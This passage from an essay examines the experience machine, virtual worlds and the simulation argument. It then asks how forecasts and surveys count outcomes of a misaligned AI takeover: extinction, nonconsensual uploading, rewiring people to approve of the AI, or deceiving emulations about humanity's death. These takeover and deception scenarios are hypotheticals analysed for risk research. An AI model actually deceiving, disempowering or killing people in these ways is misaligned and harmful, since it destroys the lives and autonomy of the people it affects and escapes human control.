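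Splitting Boris's life in this way therefore accounts for less than a third of the total change, though choosing for a stranger may also have weakened the bias. Still, 45 per cent of the students thought Boris should choose reality, even though most of his enjoyable experiences had come from the machine.

Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students might have had a good reason to stay in the machine, since leaving would mean losing everyone they knew. Weijers ran two relevant surveys of American adults, both offering a permanent place in a machine with better experiences than real life and enhanced versions of the user's favourite people. In the second, the participant's real family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Acceptance rose from 42 per cent in the first survey to 68 per cent in the second, and Weijers concludes that people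 matter more to us than reality does. A hedonist could answer that more participants accepted because staying in the real world had become lonelier.

In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) also looked at who accepted the first offer. People were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week. Weijers cautions that he examined many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance.

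Hindriks and Douven's results might mean that people dislike tanks and electrodes more than they value reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who takes the pill still perceives the real world. What they give up is feelings that suit the situation, such as grief at a funeral.

Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers judge these scenarios better than laypeople do. The philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople ignored the terms of the scenario or added to them. One philosopher answered, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question concerned only what would be good for the person choosing.

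Richard Rowland instead made the two lives equally happy. More than 90 per cent of participants then chose reality for the stranger, but Rowland gave them no way to answer that the lives were equally good. Someone who thought reality probably had no value could still have chosen it, since the stranger would be just as happy either way and reality might matter.

These studies weaken Nozick's argument by offering other explanations for why people refuse the machine. They don't show that only experiences matter, since a biased judgement can still be correct. Cohen would also deny that it is always irrational to prefer what one already has, because he thought existing valuable things deserve some loyalty even when better replacements are available. Status quo bias also doesn't explain our reaction to the deceived children, who are not choosing whether to leave a familiar life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek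 and Peter Singer suspect that in such comparisons we prefer the life in touch with reality because it does more good for others, which is a moral reason and not a fact about how well the life goes for the person living it.

### What a simulated world need not share with the machine

Nozick's machine combines several features that an AI could combine differently. The table assumes that all the simulated people are conscious.

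| | Did the person choose it? | Are other minds there? | Do people make their own choices? | Do they know the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Case A, consenting uploads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case B, uploads without consent | No | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI |
| Case E, new simulated people | No, they began there | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI | Depends on the AI |

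Case A (consenting uploads) has only the choice to enter in common with the experience machine, and that choice is the machine's least objectionable feature. Someone who refuses Nozick's offer because they want to write a novel themselves has no reason yet to refuse a simulation in which they could write one and other people could read it.

Case B (uploads without consent) could be worse than the experience machine in one respect, because its inhabitants never agreed to be uploaded. But an AI that killed and scanned everyone might still let their emulations live together and tell them what had happened. Their later friendships would not be false just because the AI had wronged them by killing and uploading them.

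Deception doesn't require a simulation either. An AI could keep altered humans or bred creatures in a sealed building and show them false news about the world outside. They would have living bodies and real companions but might understand their situation less than the uploads in case A.

Nozick considered a machine that gave everyone the same illusion, with each person having a matching part of it. He thought this might be less objectionable but was "objectionable nevertheless", because we want what we share with others to be real. He set aside the question of whether the machine's contents might themselves be a real world.

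### Chalmers on virtual worlds

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real and that people can live meaningful lives in them.

1. A virtual tree exists as a digital object, a pattern of activity in a computer.
2. It has effects. It can block a path, and it can lead someone to walk round it.
3. It doesn't depend on anyone's mind, since it can remain in the world after everyone has logged out.
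4. People who know that the tree is virtual, and are used to such things, are not under an illusion when they see it.
5. Much of what gives life meaning, such as friendship, learning and working with others, depends on what people do and how they relate to one another, and they can do these things in a virtual world.
6. So a life in a virtual world can be meaningful in much the same way as a life outside one.

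Chalmers distinguishes virtual worlds from Nozick's experience machine, whose users have scripted experiences. People in a virtual world make choices that affect what happens. He also doesn't count it against virtual worlds that they are man-made, since cities are largely man-made too and people live good lives in them.

The philosophers Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman reject the first part of this argument. They compare virtual objects with the props in a game of make-believe. When children pretend that tree stumps are bears, only the stumps exist. Similarly, the data behind a virtual dragon exist, but on this view the dragon is a fiction. Someone who spent ten years climbing virtual mountains would have done something real with a computer, but the mountains would have been fictional too.

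Chalmers partly accepts the objection. He agrees that a virtual kitten isn't a real kitten, because being a kitten requires a certain biology, whereas a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it calculates. The objection therefore has more force against some achievements than others. It casts doubt on whether someone in a simulation has really climbed a mountain or grown a garden, but two people who argue about politics in a virtual café are really arguing. Even virtual bread could matter if the inhabitants felt hunger and the bread relieved it, and sharing it with a hungry child would be a real kindness.

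The objection also affects people differently depending on where they came from. When a newly uploaded botanist says "tree", she means the living plants she studied on Earth, so she would be wrong to think a simulated tree was one. Chalmers argues that people who had always lived in a simulation would use the word to mean the digital objects around them, so most of what they said about trees would be true. On this view, the inhabitants of case E (new simulated people) could know their own world quite well without knowing about the computation underlying it, much as people knew a good deal about water before they knew about molecules.

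Evidence from existing virtual worlds is limited. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) points to Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. These users still eat, sleep and see their families outside it, so their satisfaction shows that virtual activities can add something to a life, but not that a whole life could consist of them.

### If our own world were a simulation

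As far as we know, nobody has lived entirely in a simulation, but it's possible that we all do. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is very probably true: almost no civilization at our stage survives long enough to be able to simulate its ancestors, almost no civilization with that ability wants to use it, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations like ours that run such simulations, and *N* the average number each of those runs. If every simulation contains as many people as the history it copies, the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). Suppose one civilization in a thousand runs simulations, and each of those runs a million. Then *fN* is 1,000, and about 99.9 per cent of such people are simulated. If only one civilization in a billion runs them, with the same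 million each, *fN* is 0.001 and the share falls to about 0.1 per cent. The argument depends on simulated people being conscious, so anyone who denies that can reject the conclusion.

The possibility that we already live in a simulation is useful to consider even for someone who thinks it very unlikely. Suppose physicists proved that our universe had always been a simulation. A woman who had been happily married for forty years would be astonished, but she would have little reason to conclude that her husband had never loved her. He would be as conscious as he was before the discovery, and he would still have sat by her hospital bed. If their marriage was valuable all along, being simulated does not by itself remove the value of a life.

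Status quo bias could affect this judgement too, since we may defend a simulated marriage only because it would be the one we already have. We can check this by reversing the discovery. People who had always believed they lived in a simulation might be excited to learn that their world was the original one, but it would be odd for them to think that their marriages had suddenly become much more valuable. The judgement seems to hold in both directions, although nobody has tested these two cases on the scale of the experience machine surveys.

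Discovering that we live in a simulation would still matter. Astronomers might learn that distant galaxies were only images, and religious believers might have to rethink who created the world and why. People would also have reason to worry that somebody could switch the simulation off. It would be much worse to discover that only one person was conscious and everyone else only appeared to be. Bostrom calculated that simulations with one conscious person would have to outnumber full simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

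The comparison supports case E most directly, because its inhabitants, like us, would never have lived anywhere else. It is less reassuring about case B. If our world has always been a simulation, nobody took us out of another one, whereas people uploaded without consent would have lost the Earth, their bodies and perhaps their lives. Even if their new world were a good place to live, it might not make up for those losses.

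### One teacher in three worlds

To see what deception and isolation each take away, suppose an AI has emulated a schoolteacher and can run her in any of three simulated worlds. She is conscious, makes her own choices and is equally happy in all three. A hedonist would have to say the three lives are equally good for her.

In the first world she is the only conscious person, and her husband and pupils are hollow characters. Carlsmith's *contact with reality* describes an even cruder version, in which other people are like low-resolution cardboard cut-outs that vanish when the user looks away, and the machine interferes with the user's judgement so that they seem real. An AI that cared only about each person's contentment might have a reason to separate people like this, because a real husband can leave and real pupils can be unkind, while imitations would do whatever kept her happy.

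She would not be quite the "indeterminate blob" in Nozick's tank, because her choices are her own. She could be patient with a difficult pupil, and if she proved a theorem, the proof would be real. But her patience would help nobody. She would spend decades loving people who did not exist, and if she gave up a promotion to care for her sick husband, she would have made the sacrifice for no one. Nozick's example of the deceived children applies even more strongly to her, since the people who deceived them at least existed.

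In the second world her husband and pupils are conscious emulations, and everyone knows they live in a simulation. Most of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine no longer apply. She teaches real pupils, who remember her lessons and may disagree with her. She can also learn about the world outside through cameras and telescopes, if the AI allows it. The remaining objection is that she loses direct contact with nature. Someone who loved walking in old forests might find that no simulation made up for this, while someone who had spent their life in libraries might hardly notice.

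In the third world the people around her are just as conscious, but the AI has deceived them all. One night it killed and scanned everyone on Earth, then started their emulations in a copy of the same morning. The teacher gets up, complains about the weather and goes to work. Her husband's affection is real, though whether he is the man she married depends on whether people survive uploading. Her pupils learn from her, but some of what she teaches them is false, such as that they may one day travel to Mars and that humanity will decide its own future.

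| | Alone among hollow characters | Shared, and everyone knows | Shared, and everyone is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone return her love? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does her teaching help anyone? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does she know what kind of world she lives in? | No | Yes | No |
| Can she object to how the AI treats her? | No, because she doesn't know about it | Yes, though the AI may ignore her | No, because she doesn't know about it |

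The third life seems much closer to the second than to the first, at least to anyone who cares most about other people. Weijers's surveys give this some support, since many participants cared less about staying in reality once their families had left it. But the deception is a serious wrong even if it has little effect on the inhabitants' daily lives. It hides the deaths of everyone on Earth from the people with the most reason to mourn them, and the inhabitants can't ask for more control over their world if they don't know that anyone else controls it.

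Deceiving people is also worse than leaving them ignorant. If our universe is a simulation, its makers may just never have told us, and we have always been free to wonder whether it is one. The AI in the third world, by contrast, deceived people by building a copy of a familiar morning so that nobody would ask what had happened during the night.

The AI could end that deception by telling everyone the truth. They might be furious, and some might prefer to forget, as many of De Brigard's students did. But they would still have one another, whereas the teacher in the first world would learn that she had never had anyone.

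## How forecasts, surveys and public warnings count this outcome

In the last of the schoolteacher's three worlds, every human body is dead, yet eight billion people seem to be eating breakfast. It is hard to say whether someone who had forecast human extinction would have been right. Most published estimates of the risk from AI don't cover such cases, so two people who expect the same events can give very different numbers.

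### Soares and Christiano on what counts as death

Soares and Christiano argued about this in 2023, in the comments under one of Soares's posts. Christiano objected to the claim that an AI in control would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and he thought AI systems might too, since developers train them to imitate humans and to be kind to people. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

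Soares explained why he told people he expected everyone to die without mentioning emulations. Most people he met doubted that an upload would be them. If industrial expansion destroyed their bodies and somebody later ran a stored scan of their brains, he thought most of them would call that death, whether the scan ended up in an alien zoo or was "granted a lovely future". He also thought such outcomes unlikely. But he accepted that omitting them might mislead people, and he considered adding a footnote to say that his prediction didn't necessarily rule out simulations of them being run later, though he doubted this would comfort many readers.

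Christiano agreed that the distinction mattered if an AI would spend only a trillionth of its resources on people, but he didn't think people had to die if it would spend a billionth. He also thought the important question was whether an AI trying to help people would do something they considered as bad as being killed. In his view, anyone with ordinary kindness would try a different plan if they found that the creatures they were helping hated the first one.

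Christiano's test classifies outcomes by what the people affected think of them, not by what happens to their bodies. Case A (consenting uploads) passes easily. Case B (uploads without consent) could pass for some people and fail for others, because some would be horrified to wake up as an emulation and others might be relieved.

Soares replied that people's wishes may not be consistent enough for this to protect them. People might agree to every step in a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with arbitrary goals might keep people and warp them instead of killing them, which is case C (altered humans).

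Another participant worried that a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying sounded too reassuring, because an AI that kept people alive might also enjoy having power over them. In that case, the participant thought, they might rather be killed. A lower estimate of deaths is therefore reassuring only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

Christiano avoided some of this confusion by publishing separate estimates for different outcomes, though any of them could be quoted as his "risk of doom". *My views on doom* (2023) gives a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of one, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

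In a later discussion, the writer Kaj Sotala suggested that most reasonable people would treat "an AI keeps some brain scans and may be cruel to them" as equivalent to "everyone is killed, or worse", and would see insisting on the difference as nitpicking. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed, because instead of going extinct, people might get a solar system or two and have decent lives. Other participants added that "killed or worse" is a different claim from "killed", and that people who say everyone will die should be able to defend that exact claim.

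Both sides have a point, because they were thinking of different kinds of survivors. Most people would agree that stored scans that nobody runs are hardly better than extinction. But if a large part of humanity lived on under AI surveillance, with families and jobs much as before, warning them that they were all going to die would have been misleading.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is unusually explicit about what its estimates count as death. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 per cent of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction. Both figures use his broad definition of death, which includes being uploaded against one's will and having one's mind radically altered by an AI.

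The rule on uploading counts someone uploaded without consent as dead even if they would object only to how the AI treats them afterwards. So if an AI scanned two people in the same way and gave one a good life and the other a miserable one, only the second might count as dead. This makes sense if "death" means an outcome as bad as dying, but no theory of personal survival makes survival depend on how someone is treated after the upload.

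Greenblatt reaches his totals by adding up three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| The AI wants to kill people, or do something equivalent to them | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average, if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction |

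The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 points and brings the average share of people who die to 50 per cent. His low figure for industrial expansion depends on a guess that an AI is about 85 per cent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares slightly or because others would reward it. He then gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough.

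Classification has a limited effect on these totals. An AI that rewired everyone to approve of it would fall under the second cause, so not counting this as death would lower the estimated chance of extinction by at most 4 points. Greenblatt also told a commenter that counting people uploaded without informed consent as dead made no big difference to his numbers.

Greenblatt expects an AI that cares at all about people to keep them in their bodies. He estimates that uploading them could take as little as a thousandth of the resources, but would save the AI less than a billionth of what it has. Whether it sheltered people or scanned them, the AI would lose resources mainly through delay, because it would have to round them up before its factories made the Earth uninhabitable. Feeding and housing them afterwards would use almost nothing by comparison. He therefore thinks an AI that knew people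 regarded uploading as death would probably spare their bodies.

The classification matters much more to people who expect an AI's care to be distorted. One commenter on the post put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter thought that if an AI that took over did retain some goal concerning humans, the result would almost always be low-fidelity simulated humans who praised the AI around the clock. Under Greenblatt's rules, this outcome, case F (hollow simulations), would count as extinction, but someone who looked only at whether the AI had "kept humans" might record it as survival.

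Greenblatt's rules still leave some hard cases. Another commenter imagined an AI that manoeuvred people into choosing between death, a basic life in a shelter, and life as an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most might choose to be uploaded, but it is doubtful that they would have consented freely, because the AI would have arranged the options. Whether they would count as dead or thriving therefore depends on how strictly consent is defined.

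Soares responded to Greenblatt's post by stressing their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humanity "something like zoo animals". He was sceptical that AIs would sell copies of people to aliens. Two years after considering the footnote, he thought the possibility was too exotic, and too close to death, to need a caveat when explaining the basic danger, though he was happy to acknowledge it if asked.

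### What the survey of AI researchers asked

The most widely quoted figures come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. To keep the survey short and test the effect of wording, they gave each respondent only one of three similar questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

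| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question covers both extinction and disempowerment, so it avoids most of the disputes about classification. A respondent who imagined case B didn't have to decide whether an emulation was human, because the victims would be either extinct or powerless. Case C also counts, even though nobody in it has to die. Case A is the exception, because if self-governing uploads owned their computers and could expand as they liked, the last *Homo sapiens* might be dead but nobody would have lost control. The answer would then depend on what the respondent meant by "human".

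The 5 per cent figure combines extinction with other outcomes, so nobody can tell how much of it is extinction. A researcher who saw no chance of AI killing everyone, but a 5 per cent chance of people ending up alive and well fed but dependent, would give the same answer as one who saw a 5 per cent chance of extinction and no chance of dependence. News reports that call the figure a 5 per cent chance of extinction go beyond what the researchers said.

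Wording can also change the answers a lot. The median estimate for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for one caused by AI advances in general, even though the second category includes the first and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw examples of other very unlikely events.

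Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the survey's question is biased towards treating AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the figure didn't result from worried researchers being more likely to respond, but it doesn't show what respondents understood by "disempowerment".

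AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". Others have adapted the question for different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent from people at a Harvard event before it began. They had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and answered a slightly different question more than two years later, so this is weak evidence that general opinion has changed.

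### Forecasting questions that count bodies

Forecasting tournaments need questions that a judge could settle, so they usually count people. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters treated humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause this by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave 0.38 per cent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years. The median chance given for AI causing one by 2100 was 12 per cent among the specialists and about 2 per cent among the superforecasters.

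These thresholds specify a number of people but not who counts toward it. If ten billion emulations existed but no biological humans remained, a judge would have to decide whether the population was zero or ten billion. The thresholds don't help with case C either, because an AI that rewired eight billion people without killing any would leave the population unchanged.

The forecasting site Metaculus, in its question about human extinction by 2100, defines humans as biological creatures who descend from the people of about the year 2000 through a chain of live births, or who could have fertile offspring with them. It explicitly excludes AIs, emulations and members of engineered species grown in artificial wombs. By this standard, humanity would count as extinct even if it continued as a thriving society of consenting uploads. Bred creatures (case D) might still count as human if they could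 interbreed with us, even if they could otherwise do nothing except approve of an AI.

More recent forecasts also count deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. An AI that killed and scanned everyone would meet this definition whatever it did with the scans. An AI that gradually took control and confined people to a comfortable reserve would not, though Yudkowsky and Soares would call this a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

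The institute found earlier that a broader definition can bring opponents' estimates closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group gave a median of about 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics about 0.1 per cent. When the question also covered severe declines in human well-being and extended over the next thousand years, the medians were about 40 and 30 per cent. The longer period probably explains much of the change, but some of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could end badly for people even though they doubted it would kill everyone soon.

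### One set of expectations, four figures

An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition alone. The forecaster in it has settled views about what would follow an AI takeover. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out new simulated people and hollow simulations. The columns show which outcomes count under four definitions.

| Outcome after a takeover | Probability | No *Homo sapiens* left | Greenblatt's rules | No humans or emulations left | Extinction or disempowerment |
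|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing human-like follows | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consenting uploads, on computers the AI controls | 10% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Uploads who would never have accepted it | 15% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Living humans rewired to approve of the AI | 5% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only bred creatures, of a new species | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
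| Unaltered humans in a reserve | 35% | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | 100% | 60% | 55% | 35% | 100% |

If the forecaster also thinks a takeover is 20 per cent likely, the published risk could be 12, 11, 7 or 20 per cent. Greenblatt's rules and the plain definition of extinction give the two closest figures. They count both consenting uploads and rewired humans differently, but the differences nearly cancel out.

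### Warnings in 2026

Public warnings are usually less precise than survey questions. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The following month, Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. Neither statement makes clear whether a person uploaded against their wishes would count as dead. Soares would probably say that most readers would assume they would.

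Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This fits his position in 2023, when he thought a takeover would be a grave mistake even if it didn't kill billions. But a reader who saw only the headline would think he was warning about extinction.

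People use the shorthand "p(doom)", the probability of doom, for different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Scribner lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, about 20 per cent from Musk and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", so his estimate for extinction alone could be much lower than Musk's or the same. Hinton called all such numbers wild guesses, but people who guess should still specify which outcome they mean.

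A person deciding whether to support a ban on superintelligence may not need a warning to distinguish death from permanent captivity, since either would be reason enough. The distinction matters more to someone who thinks, like the AI company employee quoted by Teslo, that rule by an AI would be much better than everyone dying. That person might accept a large risk of disempowerment in return for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. A figure that combines the two risks would be useless for that decision.

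### How people judge extinction

Surveys of what people expect don't measure how bad they think the outcomes would be. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied those judgements in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with about 2,500 participants from Britain and the United States. They adapted Parfit's comparison of two wars, but their lesser catastrophe killed 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or between 80 and 100 per cent dead.

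Among British participants who read the basic version, only about 23 per cent agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater. Most thought extinction was bad and wanted to prevent it, but didn't find it uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suspected participants were thinking mainly about the immediate deaths, and tested this by changing the story.

- In one version the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans.
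- In another it made people infertile without killing anyone.
- A third told participants to think about the long-term consequences, including that humanity would recover after the lesser catastrophe but never after extinction.
- A fourth added that, unless humanity died out, it would go on to enjoy a very long and far better future.

The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to roughly 40 to 50 per cent in the first three versions and was about 77 per cent in the version with a wonderful future. Many people therefore care about what extinction would prevent, but only once somebody draws their attention to it.

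People might judge replacement in a similar way. Those who think mainly about immediate deaths would presumably condemn case B because an AI killed eight billion people, and the emulations' later happiness might hardly affect their judgement. Those who had just read about a wonderful future might ask whether the emulations could have it instead. This is a guess, because these experiments didn't include a scenario in which humanity was replaced. A scenario in which everyone became infertile but conscious emulations carried on would test it, particularly if some participants read that the emulations remembered being human and others read that they were new people.

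Most research on attitudes to uploading has concerned the uploading of individuals. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge a scientist who transferred his own mind into a computer. Participants familiar with science fiction tended to approve, and those more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn him. If such traits also affect how people judge the replacement of everyone, a poll of AI researchers, many of whom presumably read science fiction, might be a poor guide to what the public would call extinction.

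### The six cases under each definition

Critch and Krueger left open whether humanity would survive in emulations because they thought the answer made little difference to most safety research. Forecasters have less freedom to do so, because any estimate they give must either include that case or exclude it.

The table shows whether humanity would count as lost under each definition if the beings in each case were the only ones left. For the survey of AI researchers, "lost" includes disempowered. "Silent" means the wording doesn't settle the matter.

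| Case | Greenblatt | Grace and colleagues | Metaculus | Persuasion tournament | Critch and Krueger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Consenting uploads | No | Silent | Yes | Silent | Left open |
| B. Uploads without consent | Yes, unless they would accept it on reflection | Yes, at least as disempowerment | Yes | Silent | Left open |
| C. Altered humans | Yes, if the change is extreme or they would think it as bad as death | Yes, as disempowerment | No | No | Silent |
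| D. Bred creatures | Yes | Yes, at least as disempowerment | Depends on their birth and whether they could breed with humans | Silent | Silent |
| E. New simulated people | Yes | Silent on whether successors count | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| F. Hollow simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if imitations are not people | Silent |
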